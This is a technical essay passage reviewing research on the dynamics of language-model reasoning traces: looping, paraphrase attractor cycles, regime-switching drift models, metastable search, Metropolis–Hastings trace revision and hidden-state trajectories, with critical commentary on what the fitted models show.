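The text of a trace can settle into repetition, but usually when something has gone wrong. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

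One cause of looping is that repeating something is easier than making progress. Suppose that in the training data, the right next step follows with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3, but the model can't tell the right step from four others. It then spreads the 0.7 over five options, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is now the most likely single choice, so with greedy decoding the model goes back every time, although its training data favours moving forward. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training small transformers to find paths through a graph.

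Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the model should have chosen equally among five paths, but it slightly preferred some of them and kept the same preferences each time it returned to the choice. It reached the goal in 44% of cases with greedy decoding and in about 99% with some randomness.

Something similar happened in a real trace when OpenThinker3-1.5B worked on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. The model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. It detected that something was wrong, but its attempts at correction led back to the same error.

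Each time a model repeats a passage, it assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, so a loop resembles an attractor that becomes harder to escape the longer the model stays in it. However, the loop's basin, meaning the set of texts that lead into it, depends on the model. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text that came just before one of the loops, it continued without looping and made substantial progress.

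Sampling at a higher temperature makes loops rarer but doesn't teach the model the right next step. In the graph task with exploration, the trained model still needed 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Repeated paraphrasing gives a clearer example of settling, because each new text replaces the old one. The update is simply

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

where P is the model's paraphrase of the text T. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran this for 15 rounds with several models. The texts tended to alternate between two forms. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, switched between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and calling it a "protection". The researchers compared each text with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. For English sentences, scores for models such as GPT-4o and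 Llama-3 ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. The cycles persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or switched between models from one round to the next.

Repeated paraphrasing has a fixed-size state, unlike a growing reasoning trace, and it does settle. But it has no problem to solve, and it uses the original sentence only in the first round. If one paraphrase changes the meaning, later rounds can't check it against the original.

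Conversations can settle in a similar way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, sometimes with copies of themselves. In those cases, the conversation moved toward a stable region that depended more on the model than on the topic. A network that solves Sudokus, by contrast, needs a resting point that depends on the puzzle.

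## Statistical-physics models of reasoning traces

When a system has too many parts to track individually, physicists often describe it with a few summary quantities, a rule for how these change on average, and noise that represents everything else. Several groups have modelled reasoning traces this way. Their models have explicit update rules, so we can check whether each rule has a resting point and whether that point depends on the question, as a Sudoku-solving network's resting point depends on the puzzle.

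### Drift and diffusion between sentences

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treat a trace like a particle that drifts in some direction while random collisions push it around:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

Here h is the model's final-layer vector at the end of a sentence, μ is the drift, W is random motion, and B sets its strength. Z labels the current regime, a mode of motion that can change from one sentence to the next.

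They collected about 9,800 traces from eight open models, with about 40,000 steps between sentences, and discarded the smallest steps as jitter. Modelling thousands of dimensions was impractical, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 40 directions, which captured about half of the variance.

A single linear rule that predicts each vector from the previous one explained 51% of the variation. Its errors fell into clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a model with four regimes, each with its own linear rule, which explained 68% on new traces. They suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, assembling an answer and getting stuck in a loop.

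One paper compares the clusters to valleys in an energy landscape, where a particle stays for a while before noise pushes it into the next one. But these are clusters of prediction errors, which describe how the vector moves, so they don't show that it settles in particular regions. Similarly, the step lengths of someone who alternates between walking and running form two clusters, even if the person never stays in one place.

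The fitted rule also limits what could settle. If u is the vector's position in the 40 chosen directions, then within regime i

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + Mᵢuₜ + bᵢ + noise

so a resting point must satisfy Mᵢu = −bᵢ. Since Mᵢ and bᵢ are the same for every question, the resting point is the same whether the model is multiplying 47 by 36 or by 37. A trace could settle into a way of writing under this rule, but not on the answer to a particular question. Good predictions don't show that the rule settles at all, because x → 1.1x is as predictable as x → 0.9x.

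The rules transferred better between tasks than between models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B's traces on GSM8K explained 73% of the variation in that model's other GSM8K traces and 65% in its StrategyQA traces. The same rules explained 48% and 37% of the variation in Mistral-7B's traces on those two tasks.

A second experiment comes closer to finding basins. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into about 3,000 traces of around 50 sentences each, and measured at each step how strongly the model endorsed the false claim. The model tended either to keep rejecting the claim or to shift sharply to accepting it. A three-regime model predicted the final belief with about 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. Two basins would produce two stable outcomes with a sharp change between them, but a model can also keep repeating a claim because it has already written that the claim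 is true.

### Waiting for a rare step

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory but no data from language models. Each state in the model is an assertion, such as an equation. Easy steps, such as rearranging the equation, link assertions into dense clusters. Moving between clusters takes a rare, hard step, such as applying the right theorem. A process like this, which stays in one region for a long time and then leaves suddenly, is called metastable.

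Suppose the first of two clusters contains ten forms of an equation, and each easy step leads to one of the ten at random. A useful substitution is apparent in only one form, and the model makes that substitution 2% of the time when it reaches that form. The chance of crossing to the second cluster is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step, so the expected wait is 500 steps. If the cluster has M assertions and the model takes the hard step with probability ε from the right one, the expected wait is M/ε steps. Kim and colleagues proved that if there are K clusters and a typical problem needs a number of hard steps proportional to K, the expected time grows as KM/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

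This kind of waiting involves no gradual progress. After 500 unsuccessful steps, the expected remaining wait is still 500. If 100 steps remain, the chance of crossing is 18%. Once the model has crossed, the chance of a correct answer rises to nearly 100%, assuming the rest of the problem is easy. The theory can therefore produce sudden rises in potential like those Bachmann and colleagues measured, without earlier progress toward the answer. It also fits the finding in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a fresh attempt could usually reach the state after a jump with the same total computation.

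Search helps by finding the hard steps and recording them. Running ten copies of the example at once reduces the expected wait to about 50 steps, but the total work is still about 500 steps. Kim and colleagues' algorithm runs several random walks to map a cluster, then continues them until they leave and records the steps by which they left. A program or further training can then make those steps more likely. Raising the probability in the example from 2% to 10% reduces the wait from 500 steps to 100. The search takes about as long as solving one problem without it, so it saves time on later problems that need the same steps.

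Making every unlikely step more likely would be less effective, because many unlikely steps stay within a cluster. Kim and colleagues also studied a related task, in which the answer depends on which hard steps a path used. They proved that a gradient-based learner with access only to the path and its immediate surroundings can't learn this task in polynomial time, because distinguishing a hard step from an unlikely easy one requires exploring the whole cluster.

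The theory assumes that the next assertion depends only on the present one. A real model can reread its failed attempts and avoid repeating them, which would shorten the time to reach the target. The theory also measures only the time until the walk first reaches its target, and nothing keeps the walk there afterward. The walk stays in a cluster for a while whether or not that cluster contains the solution.

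### Regimes before and after training

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. They also used a separate linear rule for each regime:

zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise

where s is the regime and z is a compressed version of the hidden vector. They compressed the vectors with a network trained to place neighbouring sentences of a trace close together.

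The table gives averages over four benchmarks, first for the base model and then for the reasoning model. The third measure compares the probabilities of moving to each regime with a uniform distribution over all regimes.

| Models | Effective number of regimes, K | Chance of staying, p | Distance from an even split | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
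| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only for Llama-8B and, to a lesser extent, the 32-billion-parameter pair. Harrasse and colleagues emphasize the distance from an even split, which rose in every pair, and interpret it as evidence of more differentiated transitions between regimes. But if a model stays in its regime with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 regimes at random, this distance is exactly p − 1/K. The values in the last column are close to the measured ones, so the averages mostly reflect how many regimes there are and how long they last, and provide little further evidence about which regime tends to follow which.

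The order of the sentences mattered. When the researchers shuffled them, the regimes predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule did. Randomly reassigning the regime labels also made predictions much worse, but this test was less informative because the fitting procedure had chosen the original labels to make the predictions good. If we fit two lines to a shapeless cloud of points by assigning each point to the nearer line, shuffling the assignments will also worsen the fit.

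### Discovering clues

Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, treats reasoning as the discovery of clues, some of which make others easier to find. A mean-field model replaces the details of each clue's neighbours with an average. If m is the fraction of clues already found, then

dm/dt = (1 − m)[ε + βG(m)]

where ε is the rate of accidental discovery, β is the strength of guidance from known clues, and

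G(m) = Σᵣ f(r) · C(d, r) · (ρm)ʳ(1 − ρm)ᵈ⁻ʳ

Each clue has d others that can lead to it, and ρ is the chance that the model attends to a known clue. The formula averages over r, the number of those d clues that are both known and attended to, and f(r) sets how much they help. Discovery can speed up as known clues accumulate and must slow down when few clues are left to find.

To find clues in real traces, Ai ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 Qwen3-Max traces from each of four reasoning datasets. A token counted as a clue if the smaller model gave it a much lower probability than that model's own uncertainty would predict. Ai then averaged the rate of clues over many traces to get a curve. When Ai split a dataset's questions in half, the curves for the two halves agreed closely.

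The equation fitted the first half of these curves well after Ai adjusted several parameters, including the starting value and the vertical scale and offset of the curve. Ai acknowledges that needing this many adjustable parameters makes the theory less general. The curves also differed between datasets and between the models that generated the traces.

The fraction of undiscovered clues always falls in this model because the equation has no term for forgetting a clue or accepting a false one. Like the number of lines left in a written multiplication, it falls even if the working contains errors, so it doesn't show whether real traces approach a solution. Clue tokens mark places where one model's output is improbable under another model, and they can occur in wrong traces too.

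### Freezing during training

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a prefix always grows, so a trace never returns to an earlier one. It treats two prefixes as the same state if the model's probabilities for all possible continuations are nearly the same after both. Two long derivations that reach the same equation by different routes could then count as one state, and a trace becomes a walk on a network of these states.

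Nobody can list these states for a full-sized language model, so Hu and colleagues trained a transformer with about 14,000 parameters to solve a 2 × 3 sliding puzzle with 120 positions. During reinforcement learning, the number of distinct states fell about tenfold. The network of states came to resemble a tree with its branches pointing inward, where many paths merge and nearly every state has one almost certain next step.

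A walk on such a tree can recover from some disturbances, because after a wrong move onto another branch, the path can still merge with the original one. Paths converge naturally in the puzzle because all its starting positions lead to the same goal. But different arithmetic questions have different answers, and merging their paths too early would lose the information that distinguishes them.

Hu and colleagues use the term "frustration" for the problem that arises when two tasks share a state but need different next steps. Training tends to make one step almost certain and nearly eliminate the other. They found that a short period of supervised training at the point of greatest frustration improved results, while the same training after the tree had frozen caused forgetting. During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model's responses got shorter and then longer, the same broad pattern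 as in the puzzle solver, but the language model's tree could not be observed directly. The network of possible steps freezes over many rounds of training, and a single trace only follows the resulting network.

### Relaxation over whole traces

A model can't change the tokens it has already written, but a program can revise a finished trace. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method with roots in the physics of the 1950s:

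1. Start with a trace x.
2. Pick a random position, keep everything before it, and let the model rewrite the rest. Call the result x′.
3. Replace x with x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), and otherwise keep x. Then return to step 2.

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the whole trace, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current trace is x. In the long run, each trace appears with probability proportional to p(x)^α. If we define the energy of a trace as E(x) = −log p(x), this probability is proportional to e^(−αE(x)), which is the Boltzmann distribution for a system at temperature 1/α. As with Hopfield's energy, we can compute E without knowing the correct answer.

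Sampling over whole traces differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose a question has four possible traces. One begins with "Factor" and has probability 0.4, while the other three begin with "Expand" and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights "Factor" by 0.4⁴ and "Expand" by 0.6⁴, so it picks "Factor" 16% of the time. Sampling over whole traces weights "Factor" by 0.4⁴ and "Expand" by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it picks "Factor" 84% of the time. A first word therefore loses its advantage if it is likely only because many low-probability traces begin with it.

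Now suppose the program rewrites the whole trace each time, using the model's ordinary probabilities. From an "Expand" trace, it proposes a "Factor" trace 40% of the time and always accepts it. From a "Factor" trace, it proposes an "Expand" trace 60% of the time and accepts one in eight of those proposals.

| Revisions | Chance of "Factor", starting from "Expand" | Chance of "Factor", starting from "Factor" |
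|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 61% | 89% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 84% | 84% |

In this case, the comparison with relaxation is exact. The state is a complete trace, which the program overwrites. The starting trace eventually stops mattering, and once the distribution over traces has settled, further revisions leave it unchanged. The relative entropy between the current distribution and the target never rises. But the process settles to a distribution, not a single trace, so individual traces keep changing. Even after the distribution has settled, a revision replaces "Factor" 7.5% of the time.

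The process settles on outputs to which the model assigns high probability. If the "Factor" trace contains a mistake, the program gives a wrong answer 84% of the time. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH-500 was highest at an intermediate setting, α = 4, and note that maximizing likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning.

The practical version builds a trace in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it makes ten revisions, which can be anywhere in the text so far. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

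| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| revising whole traces | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500. Revision adds the remaining 5.8 points and requires the model to generate nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2% with revision and 13.4% after reinforcement learning, but part of that gap exists because the training lowered its score from 21.3%.

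Accuracy stopped improving at around ten revisions per block, but the process may not have reached its target distribution, because a sampler can stay among similar traces for so long that it appears to have settled. Karan and Du warn that the time needed to reach the target can grow exponentially in the worst case. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute part of the slowness to choosing positions uniformly, since the next token is almost certain at most of them. Their method concentrates revisions where the model is uncertain. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two samplers in parallel, one with a low α that explores freely and one with a high α that strongly favours likely traces. The samplers sometimes swap traces, so the second can reach a better region without passing through unlikely traces.

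Karan and Du started from the idea that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of traces the model was already likely to produce. If so, relaxation could happen during training rather than while the model writes, and a reasoning model's trace would be a single draw from the resulting distribution.

*Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* (Awadhiya, ICLR 2026 workshop) also describes its method as relaxation. The method samples several traces, computes an energy for each from a measure of entropy, and weights each in proportion to e^(−βE). This raised Phi-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.7% to 90.1%. But the method only chooses among finished traces and never changes a trace in response to its energy, so nothing relaxes in the sense that it does under Karan and Du's algorithm. The gain is weak evidence for Awadhiya's proposal that correct traces lie in wide basins, because majority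 voting can also improve accuracy by combining several samples.

### How hidden states move

If a written trace were settling in a simple way, its hidden vectors should move less and less as it neared a solution. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the vectors in each layer move from one token to the next:

Δ(t, l) = ‖hₜˡ − hₜ₋₁ˡ‖

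where l is the layer. In the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, movement tended to be larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones, and the difference was clearest near the end. They then combined movement over all tokens into one score, giving more weight to layers that changed the vector most. The score separated correct from incorrect traces best in reasoning models working on mathematics and science. It was less useful for non-reasoning models and for subjects such as history and law.

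Furuya and Tanimura found that the score still predicted correctness when they compared Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces within groups of similar length, so the tendency of incorrect traces to be longer does not fully explain the result. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a measure it calls reasoning energy, which was lower in incorrect traces during final checking and synthesis. Unlike a Lyapunov function, this "energy" need not fall along a trace.

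These results count against the idea that little movement at the end of a trace is a sign of a correct answer. They don't rule out settling, because they compare correct traces with incorrect ones rather than the end of a trace with its beginning. Movement in correct traces could decline over time and still exceed movement in incorrect ones. Consecutive vectors also differ because the words differ, so a trace that repeats itself may move less than one that states a result and checks it, even if the preferred answer stays the same throughout.

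Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, measured each trace's overall path by dividing the distance between its first and last vectors by the number of tokens, and separately measured how sharply the path turned. Correct traces covered more distance per token and turned less. The greater distance per token could reflect shorter traces rather than a more direct approach to a solution, because if two traces end equally far from where they began and one is twice as long, the longer one scores half as much.

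*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that raw geometric measures of this kind depend mostly on length, because longer paths look less direct whatever kind of model wrote them. After correcting for length, it still found that the shape of the path was related to the problem's difficulty.

A further complication is what the vectors represent. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a vector's position mainly reflects the text's topic and language, while logical structure appears in the direction and curvature of the path. Two traces with the same logic could therefore stay far apart because one is about network security and the other about the weather. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that different steps of a solution occupy separate regions, even in base models, and that the geometry of late steps helps predict whether the answer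 will be correct. Pushing the vectors toward or away from the region associated with stopping changed the length of the reasoning. A trace may thus approach a common region because it is about to end, regardless of its answer.

### What a fitted trajectory explains

All of these descriptions depend on the researchers' choices. Carson and Reisizadeh dropped small steps and chose 40 dimensions partly because that number was manageable. They used four regimes for general reasoning and three for misinformation, while *How Hard Does It Think?* groups steps into seven kinds. Jiang and colleagues chose their directions by comparing traces already labelled correct and incorrect, so some separation between the two groups is expected. On GSM8K traces from one DeepSeek-R1 model, their full method ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 80% for a simple probe.

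Harrasse and colleagues addressed part of this objection with controls. They changed how they trained their compression network, removed the assumption that regimes persist, and restricted the comparison to problems that both models solved. The differences between base and reasoning models remained, so they are less likely to come from one arbitrary setting, though this doesn't show that the regimes are natural divisions of the model's computation.

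A good fit also doesn't identify a mechanism, because different processes can produce similar paths. To address this, Harrasse and colleagues fitted regimes to a reasoning model and periodically shifted the base model's internal vectors toward the same transitions. The base model then did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. This is stronger evidence than a fit, but a model that always fails a problem can only improve on it, so other shifts of the same size might help too.

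They also used the regimes to choose among four partly written traces, dropping those that seemed likely to fail. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the average gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, came in a comparison where the majority vote's score had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across runs. The regimes could be useful for prediction like this without being part of the mechanism.

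A quantity called "energy" doesn't necessarily indicate correctness either. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026), the final energy had a correlation of only 0.073 with the size of the error on arithmetic, so it accounted for about 0.5% of the variation.

A more basic objection is that a language model's update rule is extremely complicated. Llama-2-70B has about 70 billion parameters, while the drift in Carson and Reisizadeh's four-regime model has 4 × (40 × 40 + 40) = 6,560. In physics, a simple rule often produces complicated behaviour, so studying trajectories reveals things that are hard to see in the rule. In a language model, most of what needs explaining may instead happen within a single forward pass, where a summary of sentence-to-sentence movement can't show it.

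This objection is weaker for problems that need more dependent steps than a single pass allows. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study the path of the hidden states, and that the evidence favours the view that reasoning happens mainly there rather than in the written text. Wang presents this as a working hypothesis and asks for experiments that separate the effects of hidden states, written text and additional serial computation.

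A single prediction may not show whether a model will stay in a loop, which depends on the whole trajectory. *Simulators Seminar Sequence 2: Semiotic Physics*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a language model that keeps producing the same coin-flip result. The post originally claimed that the probability of any sequence must shrink to zero as it gets longer, but commenters pointed out that this is false if the model becomes certain quickly enough. With a constant 1% chance of breaking the pattern at each flip, the pattern always breaks eventually. If the chance instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all runs never break it. At the tenth repetition, both models would predict another identical flip with near certainty, but only the second can stay in the pattern forever.
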